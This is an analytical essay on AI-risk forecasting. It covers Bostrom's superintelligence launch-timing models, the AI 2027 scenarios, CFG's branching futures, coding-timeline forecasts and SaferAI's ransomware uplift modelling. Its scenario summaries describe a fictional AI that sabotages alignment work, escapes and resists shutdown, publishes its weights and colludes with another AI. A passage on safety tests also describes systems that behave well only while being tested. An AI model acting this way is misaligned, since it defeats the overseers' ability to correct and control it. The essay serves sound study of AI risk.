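| 1,400 years | 97% | 31.8% | 8.8 |
| 1,000,000 years | over 99.9% | 32.8% | 8.2 |

Bostrom calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or copy minds into computers and keep backups. Raising the figure to a million years brings the launch forward by only seven months, whereas lowering it to 60 years delays the launch by two decades and cuts the acceptable risk to a third. The estimate is therefore conservative only in the sense that the true figure might be higher, which would strengthen the case for launching but barely change the date. The result depends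 mainly on the assumption that a successful launch stops ageing for everyone. Bostrom gives reasons to think that a superintelligence could do this, but does not estimate the probability that it would.

In the timing model, raising the assumed life expectancy after a successful launch from 1,400 years to a billion barely changes the best time to launch. At 10 per cent progress a year, the best wait shortens only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A longer life expectancy makes it more important to be alive at the launch, but also more important that the launch succeeds, and the two effects nearly cancel. One participant in the discussion suspected that Bostrom had chosen 1,400 to get varied results, and thought that a billion would have filled the tables with immediate launches. Bostrom replied that the number was somewhat arbitrary, and that his fuller models would not favour launching at once even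 with billion-year lives.

### How fast people die while they wait

The model's constant death rate also favours an early launch, though it attracted less attention. With a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, that rate is 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is about 0.76 per cent, based on 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, in a world population of a little over 8 billion. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of their risk of dying comes late in that period. The model spreads the risk evenly, so it overstates the risk of dying in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three.

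Because the balance between gain and loss holds at each moment, the rule can use the actual death rate. With *m*₀ = 0.0076, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 12 per cent instead of 32. That would take 28 years if the death rate stayed constant, but the rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best launch date for them is between 9 and 28 years from now. Correcting this simplification may therefore delay the launch about as much as taking a pessimistic view of what superintelligence could do for medicine.

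Under the same rule, people of different ages would choose different dates. Someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 66 per cent, and so would want to launch now, when the risk is 50 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should wait almost 15 years, until the risk is 23 per cent. Bostrom argues that a policy which gives priority to the worst off should lean towards an earlier date, since the old and the sick have less to lose and can't wait. He rejects the opposite view, that people who reach about seventy have had a full life and gain little from more years, because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. Accepting that view would make the best wait considerably longer.

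### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The calculations so far give every year of life equal weight, however distant. Many economic models instead apply a discount rate, which gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom tries rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

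The discount rate ρ appears in the denominator of the timing rule, *p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *k*). The next table uses Bostrom's formulas with the same starting point as before, a 50 per cent risk and 5 per cent progress a year.

| Assumptions, with 1,400-year lives | Launch when risk reaches | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 32% | 8.8 |
| Discounting at 3% | 23% | 15.3 |
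| Discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | 37% | 5.7 |
| Discounting, twice as good, and risk aversion | 31% | 9.1 |
| Discounting, and life after launch is ten times as good | 49% | 0.5 |

Discounting can make the best launch date later or earlier. If life after launch is no better than life now, only longer, discounting delays the launch because it reduces the value of the extra years. If life after launch is ten times as good, discounting brings the launch forward because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon. In that case, a 3 per cent discount rate cuts the best wait from 8.3 years to about six months.

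Bostrom models risk aversion with a utility function in which extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He values *x* years (discounted and adjusted for quality) at *x*^0.74, with an exponent typical of studies of how patients and others value length of life. This is mild risk aversion, since someone with that utility function would still take a gamble that doubled their remaining years if the chance of dying at once was below 40 per cent. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. In a related model by the economist Charles Jones (2024), a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any year. Bostrom reports that Jones's answer was also highly sensitive to how quickly extra benefits lose their value.

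The paper's main set of assumptions, in the fourth row, gives a wait of 9.1 years, almost the same as the simplest model's 8.8. They agree because the delays and the acceleration added along the way happen to offset each other. The two rows between them give 15.3 and 5.7 years, although Bostrom presents his variations as robustness checks that leave the basic pattern intact. Nobody has measured how good life after superintelligence would be, and changing that input from twice to ten times as good removes most of the wait.

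### A pause after the system exists

In these models AGI is ready to launch from the start, and safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom then drops both assumptions. Researchers can probably do more once they have the actual system to study, so he supposes a burst of progress at that point. The risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent for the next year, which together cut it by nearly half. The rate is then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that.

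If AGI already exists and the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years when the five-year phase brings 5 per cent progress a year, and 4.1 years when it brings 10 per cent. Across eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk, most of the best pauses last from a few months to a few years. Of the 44 cases in which some pause is best, 32 have a pause of 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which are exactly the points at which the assumed phases end. The general advice to pause while research is moving fast and launch when it slows seems sound, but the lengths mostly reflect Bostrom's assumptions about the phases.

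The burst of progress is also a reason to hurry towards AGI before pausing, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, the risk starts at 50 per cent, and research reduces it by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. A developer who waits out the ten years and then pauses for another 1.3 would launch at a risk of about 16 per cent. If the developer could have AGI immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 per cent.

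That comparison assumes that a rushed AGI is no more dangerous than the same system built slowly, apart from the lost years of research. With Bostrom's other settings, the fast route remains better only if its launch risk is below about 33 per cent. An increase from 26 to 33 per cent does not seem far-fetched for a project rushed to finish ten years sooner.

### What safety tests add

A developer learns nothing from steady progress about whether a particular system is dangerous. Bostrom adds tests in a further model. When AGI arrives, the developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50 per cent. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer tests the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 40 per cent risk therefore has a 60 per cent chance of passing.

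After the first cut, the average risk is 40 per cent. Passing a test lowers the developer's estimate to 24 per cent, because safer types of system pass more often, and failing raises it to 64 per cent. The best plan is then to launch after enough good results and otherwise keep working, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

The benefit of testing is small, at most 3.6 per cent of expected utility in the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this to the infrequent and insensitive tests he assumed. Testing can also raise the average risk at launch, as in one scenario where the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent and the average launch moves forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years. People still gain overall because systems that keep passing the tests are launched sooner.

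The model assumes that, for a given type of system, each test result is independent of the others. The same assumption caused trouble in the reactor studies. If a system can recognise one test and behave well until it is over, it can probably recognise the next, so a run of passes would be much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

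### Longer lives by other means

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. In Bostrom's first scenario, if ordinary medicine reduced the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became available, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years with an initial risk of 50 per cent, and from 6.3 to 18 years with a risk of 80 per cent. If the discount rate were also 1.5 per cent instead of 3, the pauses would be 15 and 34 years. If near-AGI systems instead doubled the death rate, for example by spreading biological weapons, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years with the 50 per cent risk and fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years with the 80 per cent risk.

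Several participants in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. One contrasted this with the paper's treatment of safety research, which has four phases, eight scenarios and a testing model. In the tables that favour an early launch, the probability of achieving a long life by other means is zero.

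In the choice between launching superintelligence now and never, suppose medicine has a probability *s* of giving people alive today the same 1,400 years without superintelligence. The break-even risk is then 97 per cent multiplied by (1 − *s*). A 10 per cent chance lowers it to 87 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance lowers it to 49 per cent. Someone who thinks such medicine unlikely in the next few decades can therefore leave this possibility out, as Bostrom does, without much error.

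Other participants asked about cryonics, the preservation of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, someone who dies while waiting for superintelligence may still benefit from it. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait, but he thought that cryonics faced formidable social obstacles and that medical progress against ageing had been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which is another reason to put any pause as late as possible. He acknowledged that he had given no numbers.

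### Future generations

Most of the objections concerned people who do not yet exist. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas a failed launch would also prevent all later generations from existing. One critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality.

Under Binder's rule, the launch date depends heavily on whose death counts as the cost of waiting. If the initial AI risk is 50 per cent and safety progress reduces it by 5 per cent a year, Bostrom's rule gives a launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32 per cent. With the same estimates, if only the survival of humanity counts and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the launch comes after 64 years, at a risk of about 2 per cent.

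A person might also give future generations some weight without giving them priority over everyone alive. The reader who reproduced the timing model tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which by the timing formula lowers the launch risk from about 19 to 6 per cent. A fairly small sacrifice thus removes two thirds of the risk, at least when safety progress is that fast.

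The same reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no one to have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even with the same consequences, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points may explain why the second option seems worse than the first, but they don't show that the first is good.

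Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his considered position, though he thinks it could be one component of a more complex view. He had written earlier papers from the standpoint of all future generations. He also argued that the person-affecting view describes how governments act better than a view that weighs all possible future people equally, since governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. One of Bostrom's supporters cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked about human extinction in the plainest terms did not find it uniquely bad. Surveys could narrow the dispute over what people care about, but they could not settle how much weight future people ought to have.

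### Would each generation wait again?

Future generations also raise a problem within the person-affecting view, because if only existing people count, the population whose interests determine the launch date changes over time. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that a model giving a three-year delay today would give another three-year delay next year, and so on indefinitely.

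In the simple model, the calculated launch date stays the same as time passes. The acceptable risk depends on the death rates and the speed of research, which don't change with the date, while the launch risk keeps falling. A population that calculates a wait of 8.8 years today will therefore calculate 7.8 years next year.

Repeated postponement is a greater concern with realistic mortality. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so they would prefer to launch before the risk falls to 12 per cent. But by their preferred launch date, children will have joined the population, and the average death rate may still be near 0.76 per cent. The population at that time would then prefer to wait until the risk is 12 per cent, 28 years from today. Each group postpones the launch planned by the previous one, but the launch does eventually happen.

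Bostrom describes ways the launch could be delayed indefinitely. One is hyperbolic discounting, where people give far more weight to the immediate future than to anything later. They resolve to launch in ten years, and when the day comes they decide to wait another ten. Another is that the people who control the launch may always be people who are neither old nor ill and who prefer to wait for decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and that the risk of it is greater if a single company or an international body controls the date.

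### Who could carry out the plan

Competition is otherwise missing from these models, which assume that one decision-maker can choose the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges this and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways an attempt to pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, a pause that comes too early might discredit a later one, and a temporary ban might become permanent. A critic replied that several of these describe a pause that fails, so they don't count against one that works. A forecaster still needs to know how likely each outcome is, and Bostrom's paper gives no probabilities.

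Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up its lead over competitors to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says any current lead is only a few months, while many of the best pauses in his tables last 1.3 years or more.

His own figures show that the best launch date for a single planner can be a bad one for a company in a race. Suppose the leader has a six-month head start and a system with a 50 per cent risk. Six months of safety work would bring the risk down to about 33 per cent, and the full 1.3 years would bring it down to 26 per cent. But if the leader keeps working after six months and a rival launches a system without this safety work, the world faces the original 50 per cent risk. Launching at six months is then the better choice, unless the leader can persuade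 the rival to wait or share the safety work with it.

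## AI 2027 and other written scenarios with branches

Bostrom's timing models leave out rival companies, spies and governments, which are hard to put into a formula. A written scenario can include them, because the writer only has to decide what each of them does next. But the writer can follow only a few of the many possible paths.

AI 2027 is a widely read branching scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which humans stay in control.

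### Writing the story

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland began the project in early 2024, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean joined them. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's report. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again.

AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The games are useful for finding moves that a lone writer would miss, but they are weaker evidence of what real officials would do, since players know they are in a game about dangerous AI.

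After 2026 the trends are a poor guide, because in the story AI has begun to speed up AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve one and a half times as fast as they would without AI, and the multiplier keeps rising. The team thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than they described, so a year of the story might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

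Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland says the team tried to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. For example, they had to give the AI systems a specific goal, and chose one that he recalls thinking was perhaps 10 or 20 per cent likely.

Picking the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem, because it would have left out surprises. Lifland imagines a 3 per cent chance each month of something very strange happening. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. Lifland thinks the team probably put in too few surprises.

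### One vote and two endings

In early 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, which leaves China only a few months behind. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is sabotaging their alignment work. After someone leaks their warnings to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

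If the committee votes to carry on, Agent-4 designs successors that share its goals. They spread through companies and government, build a robot economy, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and uses its lead of a few months to get it working. It succeeds, although nobody can be sure of that at the time.

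The team wrote the first ending before the second and considered it more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they added the second partly to show what success might look like and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had much longer to solve alignment, but they couldn't find believable international politics for it.

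The two endings of AI 2027 aren't necessarily equally likely, and they cover only two of four possible paths. The committee votes on whether to slow down, and the resulting AI could be safe or misaligned either way. The story leaves out the path where the committee slows down and the AI is still misaligned, and the one where the company races ahead and the AI happens to be safe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the committee slows down with probability one third, and that the AI then turns out safe 40 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent if the company races. The two published endings then cover 13 + 57 = 70 per cent of the probability. A vote to slow down raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points, but most slowdowns still end badly. A reader who compared only the two endings would conclude that the vote decides whether humanity survives.

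### Changing two assumptions

AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), works as a written sensitivity test of AI 2027. It keeps the dates of AI 2027 but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain's closest American rivals are one month behind instead of three to nine, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

Agent-4 expects trouble, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy forms an alliance with China's leading AI. When the American government orders the original shut down, Agent-4 publishes its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and offers its services to dozens of governments. Iran attacks an American company's data centre. The two misaligned systems put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they make a deal with Elara-3, an aligned AI owned by one of OpenBrain's rivals.

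| Story | American rivals | Agent-4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race | 3–9 months behind | stays in use | AI kills almost everyone |
| AI 2027, slowdown | 3–9 months behind | accepts shutdown | humans stay in control |
| Competing AIs | 1 month behind | escapes | humans keep Earth and a quarter of space |

It is hard to tell which change produced the new outcome. It would have been easier with two more stories, one with close rivals and a docile Agent-4, and one with distant rivals and an Agent-4 that fights back. The second might end much worse, because there might be no Elara-3 to bargain with. The writer also changed some smaller assumptions: alignment is slightly easier, the American government is more competent, and AI is better at persuasion. He says Elara-3 turns out aligned partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

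The test exposed a flaw in the original scenario's slowdown ending, in which Agent-4 accepts its shutdown. Kokotajlo, commenting on the new scenario, admits the flaw and says Agent-4 would probably have found some way to resist. The hopeful branch therefore depended on a structural assumption that a reader could easily miss. Kokotajlo also finds the new story's sudden upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's war games.

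AI Futures Project kept the date fixed to isolate the other changes. It adds that much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, since it depends more on how fast AI improves once it automates research. But Lifland told AXRP that the date and the speed are linked. If AI can fully automate coding soon, that would suggest each advance takes relatively little computing power and research, so later advances should come quickly too. A version set in 2035 should therefore probably move more slowly, giving the committee more time.

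### Crossing two variables

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), organises its five scenarios more systematically, by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings.

Crossing two variables with two settings each gives only four combinations, so it can't have produced the five scenarios by itself. CFG started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries have agreed to limit it. These questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The researchers discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with the help of 20 experts.

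CFG discarded some combinations because it judged them implausible. For example, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the United States and China unless AI has automated AI research, which removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. It discarded others to make the scenarios more useful. It left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, although it didn't consider these futures unlikely. The share of the ten endings that are bad is therefore not an estimate of how likely a bad ending is. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

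The scenario called Plateau shows how a set of branching stories can help a government plan. Progress has slowed, and the leading company bets on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but cheap open models spread and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, another company soon releases an open model of similar power, hackers remove its safeguards, and ransomware cripples shops and local governments. A government that allows open release does well in the first ending and badly in the second. From the stories, it can learn before the run ends that it needs better defences against hackers, but to decide whether to ban open release, it would need to estimate how likely each ending is.

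This split also differs in kind from the one in AI 2027, which depends on a committee's vote. Officials might influence that vote, but they can only prepare for the result of a training run.

Agreement between the two projects is weak evidence for either, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts and CFG used AI 2027's projections of computing power as a benchmark for its own.

### Why 2027

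Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note to AI 2027 that the story depicts roughly their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It is later than the most likely year because AGI can't arrive much sooner than expected but could arrive much later. In one version of Lifland's model, the most likely year for automated coding, an earlier milestone, was 2027. The median was February 2029, and there was a one in ten chance of it arriving after 2052.

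The date also partly reflects Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, which was 2027. His median had moved later by the time they published, and Lifland's was around 2031. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes. The model behind the date served mainly to explain their reasoning, and they did not use it to generate the story.

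### The shape of the curve

That model, from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two methods starts from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on METR's kind of task, while Nikola Jurkovic's estimate was about six weeks.

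They then had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to steady exponential growth and 45 per cent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10 per cent to growth in which each doubling takes 10 per cent longer. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take

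*T*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) months.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes 16.3 doublings, and going to six weeks (250 hours) takes 10. The table applies the formula to both, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and leaves out the rest of the model, including any help AI gives to AI research.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten-year horizon | Six-week horizon |
|---|---|---|
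| 10% longer | March 2039 | February 2031 |
| the same | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| 1% shorter | November 2030 | October 2028 |
| 5% shorter | June 2029 | March 2028 |
| 10% shorter | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| 15% shorter | July 2027 | March 2027 |

Moving from steady growth to doublings that each take 10 per cent less time than the last brings Lifland's date forward by three years. The shape of the curve also determines how much other disagreements matter. The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which separates their dates by 28 months with steady growth but by only eight months with the shrinking doubling times.

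In the shrinking case, the total time approaches *T*/(1 − *r*) as *n* grows. This limit is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 and the curve reaches any threshold by then.

In 2025 a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model, and this property was one of the main things they criticised. The forecasters had given no evidence for the figure of 10 per cent and had not treated it as uncertain. Another reader changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved back to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, which is absurd for a system that could barely do anything. Lifland and Jurkovic's page now includes Lifland's answer that anyone who lowers the starting point that far should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. This is reasonable,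 but the user then has to supply a judgement that the model lacks.

The critic found other mistakes. The forecasters had cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it as a reason to expect acceleration, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. They had also publicised a graph that did not match a typical run of their model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they would fix these mistakes and paid the critic $500 for finding them. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But they still thought superhuman coders were a serious possibility by 2027, and argued that nobody could forecast advanced AI from data alone. They said that without the built-in acceleration, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall significantly but stay above 10 per cent. Their updated models gave a chance of roughly 25 to 40 per cent.

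Lifland argues for acceleration on the grounds that AI will eventually do better than people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which steady doubling can never produce. He also thinks that someone who can manage a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many. The critic doubted that this applies to current AI, which learns from examples, because examples of long projects are much scarcer than examples of short ones. Even if Lifland is right, it follows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point, which could be in 2027 or 2050. He told AXRP that how hard it is to set the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations.

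The forecasters' model let outsiders change one number and discover how little the starting point mattered, which a hand-drawn graph would not have allowed. One participant in the discussion therefore went a little too far in saying that the forecasters might as well have drawn the graph by hand if the result is so sensitive to parameters chosen by intuition.

### What moved the forecast

Assumptions other than the curve's shape also had a large effect. When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, his median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months. Making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones added another five.

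A coding error had also distorted the second method, which estimates how long it takes to get from good scores on a research test to real engineering work. The forecasters wanted AI's contribution to research to grow gradually. In their example, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. Halfway through, it should make research 1.87 times as fast, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this shifted the median by about nine months.

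In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models did, in significant part because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point.

The new model also measures growth in time horizons against "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data, instead of against calendar time. If investment in chips slows, the predicted growth slows too. Lifland now gives about 90 per cent to superexponential growth, with a wide range of possible rates. He has therefore become more confident in the assumption that the critic attacked, although his forecast has moved later. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the old curve showed growth against time.

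### Checking the story against events

The group has since graded its predictions for 2025. It first found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later gave figures of about 75 per cent and then 70 to 90 per cent. In the scenario, AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027, about two years after publication. AI would reach that point in the spring of 2028 at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, or in the middle of 2027 at 90 per cent.

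This is a good result for a detailed forecast, but it mostly tests the part of the story that extended existing trends. It can hardly distinguish steady doubling from growth in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. A year after March 2025, steady doubling gives an 80 per cent time horizon of 95 minutes, and shrinking doubling times give 115. In the AXRP interview, the host put METR's latest 50 per cent horizon at about 14 hours, and Lifland guessed that it had been about two hours a year earlier. If so, it had doubled about 2.8 times, which is between the 2.7 doublings that steady growth predicts for the first year and the 2.9 predicted by shrinking doubling times.

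Nor does a correct pace make either ending more likely. Both endings follow from the same events up to the committee's vote, so those events are equally probable whichever way the vote goes. In Bayes' rule,

odds of racing after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | race)/P(evidence | slowdown),

and the last fraction is 1. Someone who thought racing twice as likely as slowing down in April 2025 should think so still, even if every prediction for 2025 had come true on time.

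The pace could matter indirectly, because slower progress gives researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to pass laws, and either might change the vote or what follows it. But the scenario doesn't estimate that effect, and its grades don't measure it. Evidence about the branch would have to come from events that are more likely before one vote than before the other, such as what a company does with a valuable model after its own tests find signs of misalignment.

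## Models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Forecasters of cyberattacks can start from a record of past cases, though a patchy one, whereas the later events in AI 2027 have no precedent. Criminals already attack thousands of companies every year, so an analyst can estimate the damage they do now and then ask how much more they would do with AI. Uplift is the increase in attackers' success, number or speed that comes from using AI.

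In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a method for estimating risks from AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the damage without AI, pick test scores that indicate how much an AI could help, ask experts what each score implies for each factor, and simulate the total risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of attack. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

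### One scenario without AI

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The attackers range from an amateur with $1,000 to the best unit of a leading state. Murray and colleagues kept scenarios that were common, realistic and distinct, and in which they expected AI to make a difference. The scenarios therefore can't show how often AI helps attackers in general, and adding up their risks doesn't give the total risk from cybercrime.

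One scenario covers ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment to release it. The attackers work in groups of about ten, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The yearly damage is the number of groups multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The table gives the estimates without AI. The damage has two parts, and the ransom figure is an average that includes the 70 per cent of victims who pay nothing.

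| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of success | not given | 6.4% | not given |
| Ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1,500,000 |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. This is the baseline level of harm, before AI adds to it.

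The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at nine steps, which range from 50 to 90 per cent. If AI raised each of these by a tenth of its value, the overall chance would be multiplied by 1.1⁹, or 2.36. It would rise from 6.4 to 15 per cent, and the damage would more than double.

The number of attempts is much less certain. Murray and colleagues made three estimates: 150 from the hours a group can work, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group needs. They settled on 200. They got the 350 by dividing about 35 successful attacks a year by an assumed success rate of 10 per cent. The model then multiplies attempts by a success rate, so an analyst who trusted those records could use the 35 successes directly, which would give a baseline of about $285 million.

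The lower baseline fits data on ransom income better. If all ransomware criminals earned as much as the ones in this scenario, their worldwide income would be about $600 million a year. With 35 successes per group, it would be about $1.7 billion. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. But this comparison relies on a guess that there are about 3,000 such criminals, and it covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage.

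### From a test score to an attacker's chances

The next steps link these factors to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of problems from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies paid people to report. The experts estimate each factor for attackers who have a hypothetical AI that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

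In the ransomware scenario, each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, for a total of 50 estimates. For each one, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated everything again. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had, the system solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in their list from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they treated the system as one that could solve those 14. Their uplift estimates are therefore for an AI with different skills from the one tested.

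Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are also weak. For example, Murray and colleagues use Cybench as a proxy for the ability to extract a ransom, reasoning that it includes cryptography and that strong encryption might help in the negotiation. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this factor.

### Human and simulated experts

The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario, since each round takes so much of their time. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

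The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If two factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, or about one-eleventh. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were therefore much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten.

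Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities, especially for harder tasks. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The simulated experts agreed more with one another, but one language model produced all five sets of answers. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve both easier and harder tasks than from one that could solve only the easier ones. A human specialist checked the simulated values for implausible ones, but this might not catch a general tendency to guess low.

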